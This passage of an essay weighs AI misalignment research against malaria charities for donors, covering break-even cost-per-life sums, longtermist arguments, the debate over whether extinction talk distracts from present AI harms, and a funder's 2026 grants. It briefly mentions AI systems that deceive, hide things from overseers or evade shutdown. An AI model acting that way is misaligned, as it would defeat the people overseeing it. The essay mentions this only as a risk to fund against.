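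Safety efforts can also work against one another. Some donors pay for research that helps AI companies make their models safer, while others pay for campaigns to pause AI development. If only a pause would prevent a catastrophe, research that makes the companies look responsible could delay the pause. But a pause that binds only careful companies could be disastrous if the best hope is for them to stay ahead of careless ones. It is therefore unlikely that both groups of donors are doing as much good as they think.

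A project's expected value is lower if it might do harm, even if it is more likely to help. Suppose a project will change the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and a donor is 55% sure that it will lower the chance rather than raise it. The expected reduction is 0.55 × 0.1 − 0.45 × 0.1, or 0.01 points, a tenth of what it would be if she were sure. Azithromycin can do harm too, but researchers can measure both the deaths it prevents and the resistance it causes. A donor who can't measure a project's benefits or harms should prefer work that would help under several strategies. For example, better ways to detect whether a model is hiding something would help both a company deciding whether to release the model and a government deciding whether to stop it.

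## What the comparison looks like in numbers

Nobody has measured how much an extra dollar of alignment research reduces the chance of catastrophe. But we can calculate how large the reduction would have to be for that dollar to do as much good as a dollar given to a malaria charity.

### The break-even point

Earlier sections put the cost of saving a life at about $3,000, at the low end of GiveWell's estimates. GiveWell (2024) bases that figure on a grant for preventive malaria medicine in Nigeria, where $3,000 buys 2,189 monthly courses, enough to protect 498 children for one malaria season. GiveWell expects that without the medicine, malaria would kill 2.9 people among these children and their older neighbours during the season. The medicine cuts these deaths by 46%, saving 1.3 lives. GiveWell then lowers this estimate to one life, because its grant will prompt other funders to spend some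 of their money elsewhere.

Most of the grants GiveWell recommends cost more per life saved. For 2022 to 2024, its *Our Top Charities* gives averages of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage vaccination and $5,500 for bed nets. GiveWell directed $427 million to charities in 2025 and expects to save about 86,000 lives, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. That is about $5,000 per life saved, and the true cost is lower because some of the money had other aims.

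I'll start with $3,000 per life saved, since it sets the hardest test for alignment research. At that price, $1 billion saves about 333,000 lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill 8.2 billion people. So $1 billion spent on misalignment would save as many lives in expectation if it cut the chance of that catastrophe by about 0.004 percentage points, or one in 25,000 (333,000 ÷ 8.2 billion).

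If the risk is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the money would have to remove less than a thousandth of it. If the risk is 0.4%, the median superforecaster's estimate, the money would have to remove 1% of it, and at 0.1%, about 4%. A low risk also limits how much anyone should spend on reducing it. Removing a 0.1% risk entirely would save 8.2 million lives in expectation, and malaria charities could save that many for about $25 billion if their costs didn't rise.

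This calculation counts only deaths, so a permanent loss of human control that left people alive would add nothing to the total, although it would be terrible. But the survey's 5% includes such outcomes, so treating all of it as a risk of 8.2 billion deaths favours alignment research.

### Changing the inputs

The table changes one input at a time. The cheaper it is to save a life from malaria, the more alignment research has to achieve to be as good a use of money.

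| Assumption | Cut in risk needed from $1 billion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| $3,000 per life and 8.2 billion deaths | 0.0041 |
| $2,000 per life | 0.0061 |
| $5,500 per life | 0.0022 |
| $7,000 per life | 0.0017 |
| Years of life count instead of lives | 0.0055 |
| The malaria programme keeps saving the same children | 0.0008 |
| The research has a 25% chance of backfiring | 0.0081 if it works |
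| The research has a 45% chance of backfiring | 0.041 if it works |

The costs of $2,000 and $7,000 come from GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium*, which gives them as the range for malaria medicine in different places.

Counting years of life rather than lives favors the malaria charity, because a child it saves might live another 60 years, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill people of all ages. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* uses figures that imply about 44 lost years for each American, and I have applied that number to everyone.

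The charity is less cost-effective if it keeps saving the same children. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* considers an extreme case in which a five-year programme saves the same 2,500 children every year, instead of the 12,500 different children GiveWell had counted over the five years. The cost per life saved would then be five times as high.

In the last two rows, research that backfires raises the risk by as much as successful research lowers it. If research is more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, the donor should buy malaria medicine, however cheap the research is.

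Unless research is quite likely to backfire, these changes matter much less than the disagreement about what $1 billion of research would achieve. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (Thorstad, 2025) quotes Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill's suggestion that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. That lower bound is 0.001 percentage points, equivalent to saving 82,000 lives at about $12,000 each, a higher cost per life than that of any GiveWell top charity. An earlier section supposed that $10 billion would lower the risk by a full percentage point. At that rate, $1 billion would save 8.2 million lives at about $120 each. Nobody has measured either figure, and they differ by a factor of 100, with the break-even point between them.

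### What a sum can settle when the key number is a guess

The donor only has to decide whether research would cut the risk by more or less than the break-even amount, not by exactly how much. Suppose she thinks $1 billion of research has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On average it would cut the risk by 0.01 points, about two and a half times the break-even amount. She would have to be 96% sure that the research would achieve nothing for the two options to be equal.

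The calculation can also show that some combinations of views are inconsistent. Someone who believes that the risk is 5% and that $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk can't also say that malaria medicine saves more lives in expectation. She can still choose the medicine, but for a different reason, such as the contractualist one. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't put research first on the basis of expected lives saved unless she thinks $1 billion would remove at least 4% of that risk.

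But the $120 per life above is less reliable than GiveWell's $3,000, because GiveWell's figure comes from trials, death rates and the price of medicine, while mine comes from a number I made up. A donor with a sceptical prior would therefore adjust the $120 far more. The $120 also doesn't account for work that AI companies would have done anyway, whereas GiveWell's figure already accounts for other funders.

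### What governments should pay

Governments spend far more than $3,000 to save a life. American agencies start from what people will pay for a little extra safety. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, an amount economists call the value of a statistical life.

Shulman and Thornley use this method to argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Using Toby Ord's estimates of the risks, they calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research.

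Shulman and Thornley assume that these measures would take 0.1 percentage points off the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit comes at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures are worth the money even for people who care nothing about later generations.

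The arithmetic is careful, but the 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of the ways the decade might go, which they call a low bar. That seems reasonable to me, though they don't show it. Their best estimate is 0.5 points. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, the measures would cost more than they are worth on the cautious assumptions.

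On the same figures, a donor who cares equally about people everywhere would do better to buy bed nets. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points would save about five million lives worldwide for $400 billion, or $80,000 each. Even at 0.5 points, each life would cost $16,000. The American government could still be right to pay for all the measures, because it is comparing them with road safety and pollution rules, which cost far more per life than nets do.

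Misalignment is also only a small part of their proposal, which would give AI safety and governance at most $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate what that spending would achieve alone. If it produced a tenth of the 0.5-point reduction, it would save lives for about $4,000 each, much the same as GiveWell's charities, but a tenth of the 0.1-point reduction would raise the cost to $20,000 per life.

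In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. He begins with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP to limit the disease, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

Jones's main case assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years' time. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. He also ran ten million simulations with different inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, where the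 risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones said that he can't give the exact number but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

I don't think his percentages follow from his inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. In his model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model appears to include ten years of spending when calculating the drop in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. If we count the full cost, the best amount to spend in his main case is zero.

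His broader point could still be right. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 0.09 percentage points. On Jones's assumption about effectiveness, the spending would cut the risk by only 0.03 points. But Jones chose that assumption for illustration, and someone who thinks safety work is three times as effective could justify spending more than $300 billion a year.

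These sums leave out that slowing AI down would delay its benefits as well as its dangers. In slides about an earlier model, Jones (2025) reports that fairly cautious people would accept at most a 2% chance of extinction in return for much faster economic growth. If AI also halved death rates, they would accept 25%, since someone who avoids an AI catastrophe may still die of cancer. This is a reason to hesitate over a long pause, but a much weaker reason to hesitate over research that makes AI safer without delaying it. The calculation also covers only people alive today, who would get the cures but would not bear the whole loss if humanity died out.

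### Counting people who do not yet exist

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. People who think it is good for more happy people to exist should count this as an enormous extra loss. If ten billion people were born every century for a million years, there would be 100 trillion lives. To match the malaria charity, $1 billion of research would then have to cut the risk of extinction by only one in 300 million.

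Many people don't think that failing to create a happy person is a loss, and for them the break-even point doesn't change. Shulman and Thornley avoid the argument because voters would reject the policies it implies. A government that accepted it would have to impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, for example by building sealed underground colonies.

David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count, but shows in *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) that they may still add much less than people expect. His simplest model gives every century the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, surviving this century secures an average of five centuries of human life, including the present one, compared with 100 if the risk is 1%.

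Suppose we could cut this century's risk by one percentage point. If the risk is 20% every century, we gain 0.01 × 5 centuries, or a twentieth of a century. If it is 1%, we gain 0.01 × 100 centuries, or a whole century. The cut is worth twenty times as much in the safer world because people who survive this century are less likely to die out in the next. Someone who expects a 20% risk in every century should multiply the stakes by about five to account for future generations, rather than by a million.

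The calculation changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad considers a world in which the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would be worth 16 centuries, but only 0.4 of a century if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries. He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do all she can to survive if the danger will last only a weekend, but if it will last a year, she will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time she has.

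Thorstad doubts that the danger is temporary. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague, and points out that colonies on Mars would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence. But he deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This is the most important case for misalignment, because humanity might have to survive the arrival of advanced AI only once. It is also very speculative, since the AI would have to keep humanity safe for thousands of years.

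Thorstad (2023) criticises particular estimates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. One mistake is to treat a small cut in existential risk over all of history as a small achievement. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to fall below about two in a million per century.

Another mistake is to ignore other extinction risks. In one estimate, a $250 billion biosecurity programme would save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. Thorstad recalculated the cost, assuming a 20% total risk of extinction per century and a programme that would help only in this century. It rose to between $250 and $1,000 per year of life, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

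The third is to assume that the population will stay large. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and if they settle at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Counting 30 billion future people would lower the break-even point from 0.004 percentage points to about 0.0009. That strengthens the case for alignment research, but a project that achieves almost nothing would still fall short of the lower threshold.

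Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that these corrections are too small to matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever become almost perfectly safe, and a 10% chance that it would last until then. Together, these make preventing extinction a hundred times less valuable. But if the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> people, a hundredth of its value is still far more than anything a malaria charity can achieve. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell similarly argues that even a 1% chance of enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous.

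Thorstad answers that the 1% needs an argument. The risk would have to be high now, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a billion years. He argues that anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as one where everybody has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and that we rightly give most such futures almost no weight. Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that lasting safety is far more credible than endless carols. He said he had only been explaining how expected value works, because Thorstad had written as if it were enough to show that the case for lasting safety was inconclusive.

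I think Yetter-Chappell is right about the logic and Thorstad is right that the probability of a large future needs defending. The larger the future, the smaller that probability can be. With 100 trillion future lives, future people outweigh the present population only if our survival has more than about a one in 12,000 chance of leading to that future. I think the chance is higher, though I can't prove it. With 10<sup>52</sup> lives, almost any probability above zero would be enough, and the argument then has the same weakness as the case for paying Pascal's mugger.

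Even a donor who thinks the far future matters most doesn't have to put misalignment first. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, argues that preventing existential catastrophe shouldn't be the only aim. Its example is a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future permanently 5% worse by entrenching authoritarian rule. If a good future is worth 100 and extinction 0, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has 95. Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would accept it despite the lower expected value.

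For the same reason, Forethought also wants donors to work on who will hold power after AGI arrives, how people will treat digital minds and who will own resources in space. Forethought thinks many futures will fall between almost worthless and almost ideal. If none did, reducing existential risk would be the only sensible aim.

This argument depends on bad decisions being permanent. If people could abolish the world government after one century and then had another 999 equally valuable centuries, that government would reduce the future's value by only 0.005%, and accepting it to remove a 1% risk of extinction would be well worthwhile. Forethought believes AI could make some decisions permanent this century, but estimates of how likely that is, and of how much a donor could do about it, are also guesses.

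## Whether the problems compete for attention and money

Ranking misalignment against malaria matters only if the two problems compete for the same scarce resources. If every extra dollar for alignment research came from money that would otherwise be spent on luxuries, a person could put malaria first without objecting to AI safety work. People who argue that misalignment deserves less priority usually assume that more attention and money for it means less for other problems. This could be true of only one of the two resources.

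### The distraction argument

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editorial argues that doomsday talk encourages countries to race for better AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argues that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* makes a similar argument, and lists wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography among the harms that deserve the attention instead.

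In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2023) accused *Nature*'s editors of forgetting a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. NASA's managers aimed for at most a one in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, which carried seven people. For a technology that might kill eight billion, Price suggests tolerating a risk of no more than about one in ten million, roughly the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights. Many leading AI scientists put the risk far higher, so he calls the editorial's dismissal of it "little short of reckless".

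Price is right that nobody should dismiss the risk, but his rule doesn't determine how much priority it deserves. A risk can be much too high to tolerate in a new technology even if the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. For example, a one in ten million chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 820 expected deaths. At $3,000 per life saved, removing that risk completely would be worth about $2.5 million, far less than donors already spend on AI safety.

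The rule also leaves open whether talk of extinction distracts people. Price responds by asking why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since the same regulators will have to deal with both and early decisions about a technology can limit later ones. He admits that time and money are finite, but thinks this favours working on the risks together.

Swoboda and colleagues examine the distraction argument premise by premise. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that anything with these effects distracts people from the harm AI does today.

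They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. AI companies also have to respond to present failures, which damage their brands. Google, for example, took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks.

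Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. They cite evidence that Google searches about AI ethics held steady or grew as worry about extinction rose, and that AI ethics organisations kept getting funding. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about discrimination might want companies to remove biased material from their training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless.

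This is a good answer to the claim that politicians and companies ignore present harms, but a weaker one to the claim that they would otherwise have done more about those harms. California's legislature, for example, spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and nobody knows what it would have done with that time instead.

### What the survey experiments found

Experiments can address this problem by showing different material to different people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three survey experiments, with 10,800 people in total, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

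Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

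In the first and third experiments, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. This second effect was smaller in the third experiment, and was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons. Regardless of what they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

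In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fits the distraction argument. After correction, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and found no such effect, so the drop was probably due to chance, but the evidence is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Hoes says more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

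The experiments also measured worry, which is easier to increase than attention, because a person can rate every danger nine out of ten but has limited time to spend on them. Reading five headlines once is also very different from living through years of news coverage.

### Where attention could still run short

Institutions face tighter limits on attention than survey participants do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple version of the distraction argument, but adds that the results do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

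A regulator with twenty technical staff can't have all of them working full-time on both biased hiring software and AI systems that evade shutdown. But some work would help with both. A rule that lets outside experts inspect AI models before release could help them find discrimination as well as deception. How much the two problems compete depends on what regulators are asked to do, which we can't learn from the surveys.

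This evidence concerns competition between different worries about AI, whereas the original argument is mostly about problems outside AI, such as malaria. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues more broadly that treating extinction from AI as a global priority would probably draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration, because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether AI would draw attention from problems like malaria and climate change or from subjects like sport and celebrity gossip.

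Some anecdotes support the broader claim. Climate change was Gowers's "anxiety of choice" until AI risk replaced it. MacAskill observes that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. A student who joins an AI safety group may never hear the case for bed nets, which she would almost certainly have heard in an effective altruism group. But MacAskill gives no figures, and some of those students might not have joined an effective altruism group anyway. There is decent evidence against the claim that AI risks draw attention away from each other, but hardly any evidence on whether they draw it away from malaria.

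### Coefficient Giving's decisions in 2026

Money is easier to follow, because one organisation is a leading funder of both AI safety and malaria work. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. These are its recent commitments to the health programmes that GiveWell recommends:

| Announced | Amount | Period |
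|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $300 million | Three years |
| December 2025 | $175 million | 2026 |
| July 2026 | $1 billion, replacing the $175 million | 2026 |
| November 2026 | $3.5 billion | 2027 and 2028 |

Commitments to health and AI safety both rose steeply, whereas health commitments should have fallen if AI safety had been funded at their expense. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By the autumn, its AI giving was on track to pass $1 billion. That included its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

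However, with a month of 2026 left, Coefficient Giving had granted a little over a third of the $1 billion it had committed. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that it had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants that year, worth about $373 million.

Coefficient Giving is spending more on health now mainly because it expects much more money to arrive later, from Good Ventures and other donors. Once many funders are competing to pay for the same programmes, the cheapest ways to save lives will already have been funded, so a funder with money today should spend it before the others arrive. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions, so they can use the later money better if they start growing now.

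Moskovitz and Tuna had also wanted for some time to give their money away faster. Coefficient Giving listed this as a third factor in July, but by November Reid was calling it the main reason for the increase. The secondary factor was that safe transformative AI could reduce the need for health aid later, so taking AI more seriously led to more money for malaria in 2026.

The plan could go wrong. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains that the future money depends on the price of very volatile assets, how much of their value the owners give away soon, and how much of that goes to health. If each of these were half what Coefficient Giving expects, the total would be an eighth of the expected amount. It thinks the money is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero. Its spending forecasts have also gone out of date quickly.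 It called the increase a one-off surge in July and again in September, then committed another $3.5 billion in November.

Some of the growth on both sides is funded by the AI boom. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), any shares it gets this way will now go directly to buying bed nets, partly to keep its AI policy work independent of a financial stake in the companies. The shares won't produce cash for some time and may never be worth much, but if they are, money spent on AI safety will also have paid for nets.

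### Why growth on both sides still involves a choice

In *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, a thread on the effective altruism forum, Dalva argued that over ten years the $1 billion would do much more good in fields such as AI and biosecurity. Others replied that Coefficient Giving had far more than that to give away, and that Moskovitz had confirmed budgets were rising in every category. Dalva said this made him much less opposed.

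He may have conceded too easily. Suppose a funder has $2 billion to divide between AI safety and health. Returns in both fields are logarithmic, and at equal budgets an extra dollar does 50% more good in AI safety. The best split is $1.2 billion for AI safety and $800 million for health, because an extra dollar then does the same good in either field. If last year's budget was half as large, the best split was $600 million and $400 million, so the best amount for each field has doubled.

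If the funder instead gives each of them $1 billion, both still grow a great deal and neither loses anything, but the next dollar would do 50% more good in AI safety. Both can grow whether the money is divided well or badly, and a bad division is harder to notice when no budget has been cut. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its March letter that its money still falls well short of the opportunities and that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

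The main limit on AI safety grants was grantmakers' time, not money, which weakens Dalva's objection. The GiveWell money uses very little of that time because GiveWell does the research. Cancelling the $1 billion for health would therefore probably not have produced another $1 billion of good AI safety grants in 2026. It would have left more to spend on AI in later years, when Coefficient Giving expects other donors to be giving heavily anyway. Someone could still reasonably want to save that money if they expect transformative AI in 2035, but they have less reason to if they expect it in 2028.

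Staff are also scarcer than money because Coefficient Giving competes for them with AI companies, where some of its recruits could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety. This competition is mostly within AI safety, since these people are not choosing between that and work on malaria.

### Reasons to divide a budget

The simplest reason for a large funder to support more than one problem is that each extra dollar spent on the same problem tends to do less good. GiveWell rates programmes by the good they do per dollar, as a multiple of a fixed benchmark. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that GiveWell lowered its minimum from eight times the benchmark to six in 2026 because it expected to have more to spend. The weakest grants it will now make do a quarter less good per dollar than those it would have made under the old minimum.

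Coefficient Giving uses such minimums to decide how much to send to GiveWell. In July it halved its own minimum for health and wellbeing grants, to what it thought was about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell was still rejecting anything below six times the benchmark, so it was turning away programmes better than some Coefficient Giving would have accepted. Moving money to GiveWell would therefore do more good at no extra cost.

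This only works if the two scales can be compared, which is difficult even within one field. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how the two organisations assessed samples of each other's grants. They largely agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving's estimates for its own riskier grants were about three times as high as GiveWell's. In a similar exercise in 2022, the gap was only 27%. Coefficient Giving responded by splitting the difference. If experienced researchers can disagree threefold about grants of this kind, a comparison between bed nets and alignment research must be far less reliable, and a funder might reasonably not want to base its whole budget on one.

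Moral uncertainty is a second reason. Suppose a funder is 90% confident that only people alive today matter and 10% confident that future generations matter equally. If she weights each option's value by her confidence in each view, she may spend her whole budget according to the view she thinks is probably wrong, because it makes preventing extinction thousands of times more valuable.

Worldview diversification avoids this. The funder divides her budget among several sets of moral and empirical assumptions, and spends each share as well as she can by the standards of one set. One share might go to helping people alive today in ways backed by strong evidence, another to helping animals, and a third to reducing the risk of extinction. She accepts that this is not the best plan on any one view, in order to avoid a plan that does well on one view and badly on all the others.

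There is no agreed way to set the shares. A 90 to 10 split would match her confidence, but it would ignore that one view may have much better opportunities than another this year. If health aid collapses, or a promising new line of alignment research appears, the shares should probably change. Berger and Reid agreed on the $1 billion, although they disagree about whether GiveWell's grants deserve any extra credit for diversification.

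### When diversification protects old commitments

Diversification can also become an excuse not to reconsider priorities. A funder who has supported the same four problems for ten years can describe them as four worldviews and never ask whether they all still deserve the money. MacAskill similarly agrees with effective altruists who say they put principles before particular causes, but worries that in practice this can be a cover for "same old cause-areas we always had". He argues that priorities should change if the world changes dramatically.

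This objection applies to misalignment as much as to malaria. AI safety is now one of effective altruism's established causes, with its own fellowships and career paths. MacAskill thinks a person who moves into a newer area, such as the risk that someone uses AI to seize power, will generally do more good than one more technical safety researcher.

One test of whether a funder is using diversification as an excuse is whether the shares of its funding that go to different causes ever change. Coefficient Giving does fairly well on this test. Its health commitments have risen and fallen with its estimates of cost-effectiveness. Berger, now its chief executive, spent most of his time there on global health and at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He writes that he kept expecting AI progress to slow down, but it didn't.

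But it is easier to change the shares when the total is growing. Berger's letter says that, with nearly every fund getting more money in 2026, Coefficient Giving should pay less attention to marginal trade-offs and more to ambitious goals. That makes sense for an organisation with plenty of money and too few staff, but it also means a weak programme could survive for years without anyone having to defend it. A participant in Dalva's thread asked whether Coefficient Giving tells the public how it splits its money between worldviews. A published rule would make it much easier to tell whether the split is deliberate or just habit.

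### Society, large funders, small donors and careers

How much the problems compete depends on who is deciding. Society as a whole can easily afford to do more about both, so Price's advice to care about both is sound at that level. Even $2 billion more a year for AI safety would equal only about 5% of global health aid, and governments could take it from almost anywhere else in their budgets. The main limits are expert staff and legislators' time, which money can't quickly increase.

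A large funder has to choose between problems, but it has good reasons to divide its money among them. The more it spends in a field, the less its next dollar there achieves, and its moral mistakes affect millions of people. It also has to guess what other funders will do, as Coefficient Giving did when it brought its health spending forward.

These reasons mostly don't apply to our donor with $3,000. If a field already receives $1 billion and returns are logarithmic, her gift lowers the value of the next dollar there by 0.0003%. The better option for her first dollar is therefore still the better option for her last, so she should normally give all of it to one. She also doesn't need to hedge against moral error on the world's behalf, since other people already fund both. She might still split her gift to honour two commitments, but the split won't do more good.

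Malaria charities still need her money despite Coefficient Giving's billions, since Reid expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good opportunities than it can fund. But because GiveWell aims to fund everything above its minimum, an extra gift in effect pays for a programme close to that minimum, which has dropped by 25%. That drop roughly cancels the 27% rise that the cuts in health aid would imply on their own. Her $3,000 may therefore do about as much good through GiveWell as it would have before either change.

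A dollar is equally useful whoever gives it, but the value of an hour of work depends on who does it. Someone choosing a career, unlike a donor, therefore has reason to consider her comparative advantage, meaning the work in which she does best relative to the alternatives and to the other people who could do it. Suppose an alignment group and a malaria programme each have one vacancy. Ana would do 10 units of good in alignment and 9 in malaria, and Ben would do 6 in alignment and 2 in malaria. Ana is the better alignment researcher, but the two of them do 15 units of good if she takes the malaria job and Ben takes the alignment job, compared with 12 if they swap.

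Katharine Collins helped invent the R21 malaria vaccine as a graduate student and now runs a vaccine fund at Coefficient Giving. Only an enormous difference in priority between misalignment and the diseases she works on would justify retraining her as an alignment researcher. Most graduates have no such record, and early guesses about which work will suit them are often wrong. When Coefficient Giving hired Lewis Bollard in 2015 to lead its work on farm animals, it worried publicly that he was too inexperienced. It now credits its work in that field with improving the lives of more than three billion animals. Graduates who are unsure should therefore probably try more than one kind of work before relying on anyone's ranking of problems.

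A person can also work on one problem and give money to another. MacAskill says starting pay for technical safety research at some employers is around $1 million a year, including shares. Someone who is good at that work but puts malaria first could take the job, give $300,000 a year to fight malaria, and save about 100 lives a year at $3,000 each. That may be more than they would achieve by working on malaria directly, provided their employer's AI doesn't do more harm because they work there.
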